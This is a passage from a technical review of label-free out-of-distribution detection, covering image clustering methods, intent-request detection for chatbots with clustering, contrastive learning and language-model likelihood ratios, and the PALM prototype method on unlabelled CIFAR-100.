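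The method also worked on larger photographs. Cohen and colleagues used ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, as ID data. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to avoid using a network already trained on those labels. AUROC improved on six of the seven OOD datasets, including birds (from 93.8% to 99.4%), flowers (93.2% to 98.3%) and pets (89.7% to 94.9%). It fell from 96.7% to 96.1% on photographs of places. Cohen and colleagues used ten clusters for the 30 classes, so clusters can be useful without matching the classes one to one.

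However, ImageNet-30 is not an entirely fair test of clustering, because SCAN's embeddings for it were learned from all of ImageNet, without labels but including the ID classes. *CLUBench* (2026), a comparison of clustering methods, notes the same overlap for two other ImageNet subsets often used as clustering benchmarks.

### Can clustering recover the classes of CIFAR-100?

Cohen and colleagues used CIFAR-100 only as OOD data. Using it as ID data would require clusters that resemble its classes, and SCAN was much worse at producing these for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. Van Gansbeke and colleagues tried to recover only CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, which are groups of related classes. SCAN's accuracy averaged 45.9% and reached 50.7% in the best run, compared with 80.0% for the same network trained with labels.

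Published clustering results for CIFAR-100 are easy to misread because many papers use that name for the version with 20 superclasses, as *Bootstrap Deep Spectral Clustering with Optimal Transport* (2025) does. *Self-Enhanced Image Clustering with Cross-Modal Semantic Consistency* (2025) reports up to 71.5% on "CIFAR-100", but its figures for older methods match those methods' superclass results elsewhere, so its own result is probably for superclasses too. Comparison tables can also mix up the 20-class and 100-class versions. *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (Baydar and Akbas, 2025) lists the same 55.6% for one older method under both.

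Accuracy on the full 100 classes has improved greatly since researchers began clustering the embeddings of large pretrained models. *Exploring the Limits of Deep Image Clustering using Pretrained Models* (2023) introduces TEMI, which builds on SCAN's clustering step but leaves the pretrained network unchanged. TEMI trains small classifiers, called heads, on the embeddings and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

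TURTLE (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024, *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*) searches for the division into classes that a linear classifier can separate with the widest margin, in the embedding space of one pretrained model or of two at once. It doesn't use neighbours but, like SCAN, includes a term that discourages putting every image in one class.

Baydar and Akbas's method, ICCE, again uses each image's neighbours, but it takes every image above a similarity threshold instead of a fixed number. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised the average number of neighbours from 50 to 941 and accuracy from 81.9% to 91.0%. ICCE then combines the clusterings of 50 heads into one and trains a final classifier on the result. The embeddings come from DINOv2, a model trained without labels on 142 million images.

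Ozbey and Diochnos (2025), in *Dimensionally Reduced Open-World Clustering*, use a simpler recipe on DINOv2 embeddings. They compress the embeddings to two or three dimensions in a way that preserves neighbourhoods, and then run k-means. This gave 81.8% on the 100 classes in its better version. The table compares the other methods, all of which received the true number of classes:

| Method | Source of embeddings | CIFAR-10 (%) | 20 superclasses (%) | 100 classes (%) | Reported by |
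|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, average | The dataset itself | 87.6 | 45.9 | – | Van Gansbeke and colleagues |
| TEMI | DINO, trained on ImageNet without labels | 94.5 | 63.2 | 67.1 | Baydar and Akbas |
| TURTLE | DINOv2 | 99.3 | – | 87.1 | Baydar and Akbas |
| TURTLE | DINOv2 and CLIP | 99.5 | – | 89.9 | Ozbey and Diochnos |
| ICCE | DINOv2 | 99.2 | 74.2 | 88.1 | Baydar and Akbas |

The highest figure for the 100 classes, 89.9%, relies partly on CLIP, which learned from captions. Baydar and Akbas exclude CLIP results from their comparison because they regard captions as a form of supervision.

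The most recent result on the superclasses comes from *CAESAR* (Bacry, Devaux and Jardin, 2026), whose method infers the number of clusters from the data. It reached 60.9% on the superclasses but only 57.5% on CIFAR-10.

The 20 superclasses are harder to recover than the 100 classes because some superclasses combine things that don't look alike. For example, clouds, forests, mountains and the sea all count as outdoor scenes, but a photograph of a cloud rarely has a forest among its nearest neighbours. When Baydar and Akbas gave their heads only neighbours from the correct superclass, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 97.1%. The same experiment on the 100 classes raised it only from 88.1% to 92.1%. Low superclass accuracy is therefore partly due to the clusters grouping the classes differently from the labels. This needn't hurt an OOD detector, which doesn't require a category for outdoor scenes.

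### What better clusters would mean for the method

Clustering on CIFAR-100's 100 classes is now about as accurate as SCAN was on CIFAR-10 when Cohen and colleagues built their detector, so CIFAR-100 is a plausible ID dataset for the pseudo-label method. On CIFAR-10, the best clusters are now more than 99% accurate, so their pseudo-labels should work almost as well as true labels.

An accuracy of 88% can still mean different things on the two datasets. On CIFAR-100, merging two classes into one cluster lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and splitting a class evenly between two clusters lowers it by half a point. Eight mergers and eight splits would therefore bring accuracy down to 88%, even if every other cluster were perfect.

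Such mergers are likely to involve similar classes. On ImageNet, Van Gansbeke and colleagues found that SCAN mostly confused related classes, such as two breeds of dog. The detector would still correctly accept both merged classes. But fine-tuning would not encourage the network to learn the differences between them, and an unfamiliar third breed might be recognisable only by such differences. Imperfect clusters would then harm detection most on near and adjacent OOD data.

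The high accuracies also depend on the pretrained model. Across 26 datasets, Gadetsky and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between TURTLE's accuracy and that of a linear classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings. Clustering works well where the embeddings already separate the classes. For images unlike those in the pretraining data, such as medical scans, SCAN's 45.9% on the superclasses may be a more realistic guide to accuracy than ICCE's 88.1%.

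## Clustering user requests when intents are unlabelled

A chatbot or voice assistant supports a fixed set of intents, such as checking the weather or booking a restaurant. It should recognise requests outside that set so that it doesn't carry out the wrong action. Most detectors for this task learn from requests that annotators have labelled by intent. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats detection without such labels as a separate category.

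*Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without any In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) combines clustering with contrastive learning to detect out-of-domain requests when intents are unlabelled. The method updates the clusters and the network together, unlike Cohen and colleagues' two-stage method for images. The group, at Amazon Alexa AI, published a longer version, *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection Without In-Domain Labels*, in 2022.

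### Likelihood scores from language models

The main label-free alternative needs no clusters. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of a request $x$ with $T$ tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

A detector can fine-tune a language model on ID requests and flag any request with a low likelihood.

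Detecting OOD text by its raw likelihood works poorly when texts differ in length, because every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on long newsgroup posts and tested it against much shorter film-review sentences. The AUROC was 0.8%, so the model almost always assigned the OOD sentences a higher likelihood than the newsgroup posts. Dividing the logarithm of the likelihood by the number of tokens removes the direct effect of length, but OOD requests made of common words may still look normal.

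The likelihood ratio corrects for both by comparing two models:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ID}}(x).$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each token of a 20-token ID request and 0.02 to each token of a five-token OOD request. The log-likelihoods are −46.1 and −19.6, so the OOD request wrongly appears more normal. If a background model assigns the same tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03, the log ratios of background to fine-tuned likelihood are −13.9 and +2.0, and the OOD request gets the higher outlier score.

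The likelihood ratio also works on images. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used it to raise the AUROC of an image model trained on CIFAR-10 from 9.5% to 93.1%, with a background model trained on corrupted inputs. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) applied the ratio to dialogue systems in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. Jin and colleagues then found that a pretrained language model with no further training made a better background model than one trained on noisy text. On the newsgroup test, Zhang and colleagues reached 100% with the ratio between the original Llama 2 and its fine-tuned version.

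The ratio depends on the background model assigning OOD text a reasonably high probability. Spam messages often contain deliberate misspellings, to which an ordinary language model also assigns low probability. On a set of text-message spam, plain likelihood reached 96.0% and the ratio only 86.6%. On the Enron emails, however, the ratio reached 99.1% and plain likelihood 72.1%.

Short questions are also a problem because they contain little text. With a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio on the question alone gave an AUROC of 21.4% against general-knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model answer each question and computed the ratio on its answer as well. The ratio on the answer alone gave an AUROC above 50% in all their tests, although other combinations did better on some.

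### How the clusters enter the loss

Jin and colleagues start from a version of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. As in Cohen and colleagues' method, the pretraining therefore used labels for another task. The embedding $e_i$ of a request is the average of the last layer's vectors for its tokens.

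The method keeps $K$ cluster centres $\mu_k$ in embedding space. Each request belongs partly to every cluster, with a larger share for nearer centres:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{(1 + \lVert e_i - \mu_k \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{j} (1 + \lVert e_i - \mu_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

Without labels there is no correct assignment to train towards, so the method builds a target from the current shares:

$$p_{ik} = \frac{q_{ik}^2 / f_k}{\sum_j q_{ij}^2 / f_j}, \qquad f_k = \sum_i q_{ik}.$$

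Squaring makes a confident assignment more confident, and dividing by $f_k$, the total share of cluster $k$ in the current batch, counteracts large clusters. The clustering loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares are from the target:

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik} \log \frac{p_{ik}}{q_{ik}},$$

where $M$ is the number of requests in the batch.

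A request at squared distances of 1 and 4 from two centres has shares of 0.71 and 0.29. If the clusters are equally full, the target is 0.86 and 0.14, and training pulls the request towards the nearer centre. If the nearer cluster is three times as full as the other, the target is 0.68 and 0.32, and training pushes the request slightly away from the nearer centre. SCAN's loss similarly favours clusters of equal size.

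### Contrastive learning without crops or colours

The full loss is $L_{\text{cluster}} + \gamma L_{\text{CL}}$, where $L_{\text{CL}}$ is the SimCLR loss with a temperature of 0.5. The weight $\gamma$ ranged from 0.1 to 4 depending on the dataset.

The contrastive part needs two altered copies of each request, and the usual image alterations have no counterpart in text. Cropping a photo usually preserves its subject, but removing or replacing one word can turn a request to book a table into a request to cancel one. Jin and colleagues therefore pass the same sentence through the network twice. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training, makes the two embeddings slightly different. Tianyu Gao and colleagues, who introduced this approach to sentence embeddings, found that it worked better than replacing words or translating a sentence into another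 language and back.

The network probably learns less from dropout than from cropping, because the two copies contain exactly the same words and it never has to learn that two differently worded requests mean the same thing. Text also has no obvious equivalent of CSI's rotations.

### Scoring a request with one Gaussian

After training, the method embeds all the ID requests and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of several Gaussians. A new request counts as OOD if its density under the model is too low. Jin and colleagues tuned the number of Gaussians and chose one. With one Gaussian, the density gives the same ranking of requests as the Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, so the clusters affect the embeddings but not the score. On images, SSD also worked best with a single centre.

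Jin and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found OOD requests in the middle, surrounded by clusters of ID requests. They argue that this arrangement helps the density model. But a single Gaussian fitted to such a plot would rate the middle as the most normal place, just as a single centre did for two classes at −3 and +3. Detection still worked well, so the OOD requests probably differ from the ID requests in directions that the plots don't show.

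### Results on four datasets

Only two of the four datasets consist of requests to an assistant:

- SNIPS has seven intents. The experiments keep enough of them as ID data to cover at least 75% of the training requests, and use the rest as OOD data.
- ROSTD has 12 ID classes. Its OOD requests come from annotators whom Gangal and colleagues told to write requests outside the supported domain.
- Stackoverflow contains titles of programming questions in 20 categories, of which 13 or 14 are ID.
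- Searchsnippets contains short texts from web search results on eight topics, of which six are ID.

SNIPS, Stackoverflow and Searchsnippets test adjacent OOD detection, and their results are averages over five random choices of the OOD classes. The ROSTD training set has about 30,500 requests, and the others have between 9,000 and 10,100 texts each.

The table shows AUROC in per cent. The labelled detectors are DistilBERT and RoBERTa-Large, which is about five times as big. Both are trained on the true classes and scored by Mahalanobis distance. The pretrained-embeddings column gives the better result from two encoders used without further training, one of which is also based on RoBERTa-Large.

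| Dataset | Pretrained embeddings | Clustering only | Contrastive only | Both | Labelled DistilBERT | Labelled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 94.1 | 97.2 | 84.5 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| Searchsnippets | 82.9 | 79.0 | 88.1 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 97.3 |
| Stackoverflow | 73.1 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

On the first three datasets, the full method came within half a point of the same network trained with labels, or slightly exceeded it. ROSTD provides little evidence about clustering, because the pretrained embeddings alone did just as well. Searchsnippets provides much stronger evidence, because combining the two losses beat using either alone by more than six points.

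Jin and colleagues also report a false-positive rate, but they treat OOD as the positive class. Their rate is the share of ID requests wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD requests, so it isn't comparable with the FPR95 figures for images. On SNIPS, the full method wrongly flagged 8.5% of ID requests, and DistilBERT trained with labels wrongly flagged 8.7%. On Stackoverflow, the figures were 36.8% and 20.0%.

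These results required OOD examples as well as unlabelled ID data. The group tuned $K$, $\gamma$ and the number of Gaussians on validation sets that contained between 200 and 1,500 OOD examples per dataset. For SNIPS and Stackoverflow, these examples came from the same held-out classes as the OOD test data. A developer who doesn't know what unsupported requests will look like couldn't tune the method this way and might get worse results.

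The best number of clusters was close to the number of classes on three datasets, but on Searchsnippets, which has six topics, it was 30. Jin and colleagues conclude that the method learns the distribution of the ID data rather than the classification task.

### Why Stackoverflow was harder

The gap to labelled DistilBERT on Stackoverflow is 8.3 points, which may be partly because the classes are similar. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) describes them as overlapping substantially in meaning. The pretrained embeddings reached only 73.1%, the lowest of the four datasets, so the clusters had a poor starting point.

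Clustering alone then made the embeddings worse, reducing the AUROC to 50.8%, no better than guessing. Results also varied between the five splits, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If the initial clusters mix several classes, the clustering loss strengthens those mistakes by making uncertain assignments more confident. Finding the clusters with a separate network, as Cohen and colleagues did for images, might help, but Jin and colleagues didn't test it.

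The number of classes may also matter. Zhang and colleagues replicated the method on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents and its own out-of-scope requests. They compared it with the likelihood ratio from Llama 2 and with a labelled detector by Alexander Podolskiy and colleagues, using the same data splits for all methods. The AUROC in per cent was:

| Dataset | Llama 2 likelihood | Llama 2 likelihood ratio | Clustering and contrastive learning | Labelled detector |
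|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | 82.1 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 98.2 |

Labels made the most difference on CLINC150, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the dataset's many classes. But ROSTD, with 12 classes, was easy for every method, so the number of classes can't be the only factor.

The table also reverses Jin and colleagues' earlier finding that their method significantly outperformed likelihood scores. They had tested the ratio with GPT-2, a much smaller model than Llama 2. The newer comparison is also uneven, since this Llama 2 model has about a hundred times as many parameters as DistilBERT. On these datasets, a large language model can make clustering unnecessary, but it requires much more computation.

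### Does clustering still help with newer embeddings?

Recent work leaves this open, mainly because few researchers study clustering and label-free detection together. *LUMI* (2025) groups requests by intent without labels or a preset number of clusters, but doesn't detect OOD requests. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test requests, which the clustering method should put in a "none" category. It notes that two earlier papers on clustering with language models discarded these requests.

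Xu and colleagues do use clusters for detection, but with intent labels. They take embeddings from MiniLM, a model with 22 million parameters that they leave unchanged, and run k-means separately within each intent to find two centres. Each centre $c$ has a radius $r_c$, equal to the average distance of its training requests plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The detector rejects a request if

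$$\min_c \frac{d(e, c)}{r_c} > 1,$$

where $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between directions.

With three quarters of the intents in Banking77 as ID data, this detector had an F1 score of 86.5% on OOD requests, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are OOD with the share of OOD requests flagged. Xu and colleagues suggest that multiple centres help because people express the same intent in different ways. However, they don't compare two centres with one, so the gain could come from the embeddings. They also used OOD examples to set the width of the boundaries.

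Some evidence suggests that clustering helps less when the embeddings are good. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) compared anomaly detectors on embeddings from large language models. The quality of the embeddings largely determined the results, and detectors based on deep learning did no better than simple ones such as kNN. These results don't rule out a benefit from clustering for requests that closely resemble supported ones.

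### Length, averaging and tight groups of outliers

Even with better embeddings, distance scores can fail to separate different texts if they rely on averaged token vectors, which Jin and colleagues also use. For example, a text with tokens at −1 and +1 has the same average as a text with both tokens at 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that no Mahalanobis distance between averages can separate two such texts, and proposes replacing the plain average with attention pooling.

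Length can distort benchmark results for text, as resizing noise did for images. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested a detector that reached an AUROC of 91.9% on spam, but 53.0% when the spam and normal messages were of similar length.

He also found that a single-centre distance can rank OOD texts as more normal than ID texts even when the features contain useful information. With ordinary tweets as ID data and hate speech as OOD data, the distance score had an AUROC of 44.4%, while a linear classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 64.4%. The hate speech had a more distant centre but was less spread out. A group's average squared distance from the ID centre is the squared distance of its own centre plus its spread around that centre. For example, an ID group with a spread of 9 has an average squared distance of 9, while an OOD group with a spread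 of 3 and its centre two units away has an average of 7.

Using several centres might help detect such a group if it lay in a gap between ID clusters. But in a similar test with ironic tweets as OOD data, a score based on the ten nearest neighbours also ranked the OOD data as more typical than the ID data. That score doesn't rely on a single centre and should have detected OOD data in such a gap, so clustering may not solve the problem either.

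## PALM: learning prototypes during training on unlabelled CIFAR-100

PALM (prototypical learning with a mixture of prototypes) learns its prototypes while training the network, so it needs neither a separate clustering stage nor a pretrained model. Lu and colleagues designed it for labelled data, then extended it to work without labels. They tested the label-free version on CIFAR-100, where SCAN, which also learned only from the images, had done poorly at recovering even the 20 superclasses.

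### The labelled version

CIDER, an earlier detector that uses labels, gives each class one prototype and trains the network to place every image of the class near it. This is hard when a class is varied. Bicycles photographed from the side, from the front and in close-up don't look much alike, and Lu and colleagues found that some training images had almost no similarity to their nearest CIDER prototype. PALM gives each class six prototypes, or 600 in total for CIFAR-100, and an image only has to be close to some of its class's six.

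The network is a ResNet-34 with a projection head that maps each embedding to a 128-dimensional unit vector $u$. PALM models the vectors of each class as a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are analogous to Gaussians on a sphere. The density around a prototype $p$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, p^\top u)$. It is highest where $u$ points in the same direction as $p$, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly it falls off.

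Training combines two losses. One makes each image more probable under the prototypes of its own class than under those of other classes. The other, the prototype contrastive loss, moves prototypes closer to others of the same class and further from those of different classes. Adding the second loss raised the mean AUROC over five OOD datasets from 92.42% to 93.82% and cut FPR95 from 33.77% to 28.02%. Part of that gain could be chance, since FPR95 had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three training runs.

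Both losses depend on knowing which class each prototype belongs to, so neither works without labels in this form.

### Sharing the images out among prototypes

In the label-free version, all images share one set of $K$ prototypes, which start at random positions. PALM must assign each image to prototypes. If it used the nearest one, all images could end up with the same prototype, a useless solution that SCAN also has to prevent. PALM therefore requires every prototype to receive the same total weight from each batch of images.

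Let $w_{ik}$ be the weight of image $i$ on prototype $k$. Among all weights that give each prototype an equal total and each image an equal total, PALM looks for those that maximise

$$\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, p_k^\top u_i \;-\; \epsilon \sum_{i,k} w_{ik} \log w_{ik} .$$

The first sum favours prototypes that are similar to the image. The second term is an entropy, which favours spreading an image's weight over several prototypes. The solution has the form

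$$W = \operatorname{diag}(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P^\top U}{\epsilon}\right) \operatorname{diag}(b),$$

where $W$ has one row per prototype and one column per image, and the columns of $P$ and $U$ are the prototypes and the image vectors. The exponential applies to each entry separately, and the positive numbers in $a$ and $b$ rescale the rows and columns to the required totals. A small $\epsilon$ makes the weights more decisive. PALM uses 0.05, so if an image's cosine similarity is 0.11 higher to one prototype than to another, the ratio of its weights before rescaling is about nine to one.

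The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds $a$ and $b$ by correcting the rows and columns in turn. Suppose a batch has four images and there are two prototypes. The images start with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on prototype 1, and the remainder on prototype 2. Prototype 1 has a total of 2.5 and prototype 2 a total of 1.5, but each should have 2. The algorithm multiplies all weights on prototype 1 by 0.8 and all weights on prototype 2 by 1.33. The first image now has 0.72 and 0.13, which add up to only 0.85, so dividing by this sum gives 0.84 and 0.16. The same two steps for all four images give these weights on prototype 1:

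| Image | Start | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The total for prototype 1 falls to about 2.20 after one round and 2.02 after three, the number of rounds that PALM uses. The third image's assignment was the least certain at the start and changes most, while the fourth's hardly changes.

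Because the algorithm works on one batch at a time, PALM doesn't have to pause training to cluster the whole training set. In the labelled version, each calculation takes 32 milliseconds. The drawback is that prototypes must receive equal total weight in every batch, even an unrepresentative one. If a batch contains no flowers, a prototype for flowers still gets its full share of weight from other images.

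PALM then prunes the assignments by setting each image's smallest weights to zero, so distant prototypes don't affect it. The labelled version keeps the five largest of the six weights within a class. Lu and colleagues say that assignment and updating work as in the labelled version, but they don't report how many shared prototypes they used for unlabelled CIFAR-100 or how many each image kept.

### Moving the prototypes and training the network

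After each batch, every prototype moves slightly towards the images assigned to it:

$$p_k \leftarrow \operatorname{normalise}\Big(\alpha\, p_k + (1-\alpha) \sum_i w_{ik}\, u_i\Big), \qquad \alpha = 0.999 ,$$

where normalising scales the result back to length one. This is an exponential moving average, in which older batches gradually lose influence. A single batch has very little effect. Even if the weighted sum had length one and pointed at right angles to the prototype, the prototype would turn by less than 0.06 degrees. Slow movement keeps the assignments consistent from one batch to the next, which gives the network a steadier target. It also limits the harm from a batch without flowers.

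The network learns from a loss that compares each image vector with the prototypes:

$$\ell(u_i, w_i) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, \frac{\exp(p_k^\top u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(p_{k'}^\top u_i/\tau)} .$$

The fraction is a softmax over the prototypes, and it is large for the prototypes closest to the image. The loss is low if these prototypes also have the largest assignment weights.

PALM makes two altered copies of each image, as SimCLR does, and computes assignment weights for both. It then swaps them. If $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde w_i$ are the vector and weights of the second copy, the loss for $N$ images is

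$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2}\Big(\ell(u_i, \tilde w_i) + \ell(\tilde u_i, w_i)\Big).$$

Suppose the first copy has similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two prototypes. A softmax with a temperature of 0.1 turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the second copy has weights of 0.84 and 0.16, the copies agree and this half of the loss is 0.28. If the second copy has weights of 0.06 and 0.94, they disagree and the loss is 1.80. The network can lower the loss only by placing both copies near the same prototypes, so it has to rely on content that survives cropping and colour changes.

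Unlike SimCLR's loss, PALM's pushes an image away from prototypes rather than other images. It therefore doesn't penalise two photographs of frogs for sharing a prototype, which suits a method for finding classes.

The label-free loss has no term that pushes prototypes apart, but it still discourages them from coinciding. If all $K$ prototypes were in the same place, the equal totals would give every image a weight of $1/K$ on each, and the loss would be $\log K$ regardless of the network's output. Dividing the images among the prototypes allows a much lower loss.

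For detection, PALM drops the projection head and computes a Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings from the layer before it. Lu and colleagues don't specify how many centres this distance uses without class labels. With a single centre, as in SSD, the prototypes would affect the score only by shaping the embeddings during training, as the clusters do in Jin and colleagues' detector for user requests.

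### Results on unlabelled CIFAR-100

Lu and colleagues compared PALM with four other label-free detectors, all using a ResNet-34, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and the five usual datasets as OOD data. Their released code uses the cropped version of LSUN, which avoids the resizing fault, and 10,000 randomly chosen images from Places365. The table gives AUROC in per cent for each dataset, followed by the two means. The last row shows PALM with labels.

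| Method | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR with kNN | 84.9 | 73.0 | 77.8 | 70.4 | 76.8 | 76.56 | 74.83 |
| SSD | 86.4 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 75.6 | 83.4 | 80.70 | 71.48 |
| SimCLR | 91.5 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 81.98 | 64.48 |
| CSI | 97.1 | 66.9 | 94.2 | 80.2 | 92.1 | 86.11 | 53.55 |
| PALM | 97.5 | 69.5 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 88.07 | 43.37 |
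| PALM with labels | 99.2 | 84.7 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 93.82 | 28.02 |

The first three detectors use SimCLR's training loss and differ mainly in how they score an input. The row marked "SimCLR" probably uses the score that Tack and colleagues developed for CSI, because Lu and colleagues cite their paper for it. The choice of score alone changes the mean by more than five points. It matters more on individual datasets, and no score is best on all of them. The "SimCLR" row is the best of the three on LSUN and the worst on iSUN.

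SSD is the most useful comparison for judging PALM's training, since both methods use a Mahalanobis distance. With the same unlabelled training images, replacing SimCLR's loss with PALM's raised the mean AUROC by 7.4 points and reduced the share of wrongly accepted OOD images from 71% to 43%.

PALM's lead over CSI is less certain. It averages 2.0 points of AUROC, and nearly all of it comes from iSUN. On the other four datasets, PALM averages 87.8% and CSI 87.6%. The difference in FPR95 is larger, at about ten points over all five datasets and four points without iSUN. Lu and colleagues give only one figure per dataset for the label-free version, so the variation between training runs is unknown. In three runs of the labelled version, the AUROC on iSUN had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. PALM clearly needs less computation than CSI.

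Label-free PALM also compares well with detectors that use labels. It beat the MSP baseline (75.27%) by a wide margin, and SSD+ (85.91%) and the labelled version of CSI (84.83%) by a few points. It came close to CIDER (89.34%) and to NPOS (89.84%), a labelled detector that generates artificial outliers during training. So a better training method can make up for missing labels, at least on these datasets.

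In the table, labels raise PALM's AUROC by 5.75 points, but the labelled result comes from an above-average run. The labelled version's mean over three runs was 93.02% AUROC and 31.34% FPR95. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained it in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and got 92.47% and 33.41%. Depending on which labelled result is used, labels raise AUROC by 4.4 to 5.8 points and lower FPR95 by 10 to 15 points.

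### Why Places365 is the exception

Label-free PALM scored 69.5% on Places365, below plain SimCLR's 76.0%, and wrongly accepted 86% of the images. Labels added 15 points on this dataset, compared with two to six on each of the others. Places365 accounts for more than half of the average gap between PALM with and without labels.

Lu and colleagues note that all methods do poorly on Places365 because its images are easily confused with the ID data. Places365 consists of photographs of places, and CIFAR-100 has classes for forests, mountains, plains, the sea, roads, bridges and houses. Some Places365 images therefore probably show things that belong to a CIFAR-100 class. A detector that accepts such an image is right by the class-based definition, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

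This overlap doesn't explain why PALM does worse than SimCLR, which is tested on the same images. CSI does worse still, so the two detectors with the best averages are the two worst on Places365. PALM may do worse than SimCLR because its prototypes group images by general appearance. A prototype for open landscapes would match forests and plains from CIFAR-100, but also golf courses and vineyards from Places365. SimCLR is trained to keep every image distinct, so it might preserve more of the differences. Training with labels requires PALM to separate forests from plains, which would make it learn finer distinctions between scenes. Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and inspecting the images assigned to each prototype could easily refute it.

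### Comparison with SwAV and PCL

Other methods learned prototypes from unlabelled images before PALM did. Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced SwAV in 2020, and PALM takes the Sinkhorn assignment and the swapped loss from it. Junnan Li and colleagues published PCL (prototypical contrastive learning) a year later. PCL periodically clusters the embeddings of the entire training set, then trains the network to place each image near the centre of its cluster. SwAV and PCL aim to learn general-purpose embeddings, not to detect OOD inputs.

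PALM differs from SwAV mainly in how it updates the prototypes. SwAV learns them by gradient descent with the rest of the network, and PALM updates them with the moving average. The losses also differ. SwAV's loss is lowest when the softmax over the prototypes equals the assignment weights, whereas PALM's is lowest when the softmax puts all its probability on the prototype with the largest weight. For weights of 0.84 and 0.16, SwAV's loss is lowest at a softmax of 0.84 and 0.16, and PALM's at 1 and 0. PALM's loss should therefore produce tighter groups, which a distance-based detector needs.

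According to Lu and colleagues, PCL has a different weakness. Its training is unstable because each new clustering can number the clusters differently, so the same cluster might be number 7 in one round and number 12 in the next.

Lu and colleagues trained SwAV and PCL on unlabelled CIFAR-100 with the same network and image alterations as PALM. SwAV and PCL performed about equally well, and PALM clearly outperformed both, with an average FPR95 29.35% lower than PCL's. Elsewhere in the paper, such improvements are in percentage points. If this one is too, PCL wrongly accepted about 73% of OOD images, slightly more than SSD, which has no prototypes during training. In that case, whether learning prototypes improves detection depends on how the method learns them.

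The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to SwAV, which normally trains on several small crops of each image as well as two large ones. Lu and colleagues left out the small crops so that all methods had the same input. SwAV might have scored higher with them.

They also tested the moving average separately. Label-free PALM performed much worse without it, which supports their view that slow-moving, consistent prototypes are important. The labelled version also benefited from it and did better with a higher $\alpha$, which makes the prototypes move more slowly.

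PALM is sensitive to the temperature $\tau$, at least when it has labels. The mean AUROC was 93.8% at a temperature of 0.1, but 87.5% at 0.05, 84.7% at 0.2 and 75.2% at 0.3. Doubling the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC more than removing the labels did. Lu and colleagues chose 0.1 by experiment and don't describe a way to choose it without OOD examples. Someone applying PALM to a new kind of data would have no direct way to tell whether 0.1 was still a good choice, and might get much less accurate detection than the benchmark suggests. Users also have to set the number of prototypes by hand.

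### No test on similar data, and no check against the classes

The five OOD datasets in the comparison differ considerably from CIFAR-100 in style, though Places365 differs less. Lu and colleagues tested only the labelled version of PALM on near-OOD data. The table shows its AUROC in per cent, next to those of two other labelled detectors. One of them, kNN+, applies the kNN score to a network trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels.

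| OOD data | MSP | kNN+ | PALM with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, correctly resized | 69.2 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet, correctly resized | 70.7 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet, faulty resizing | 72.9 | 84.9 | 95.0 |
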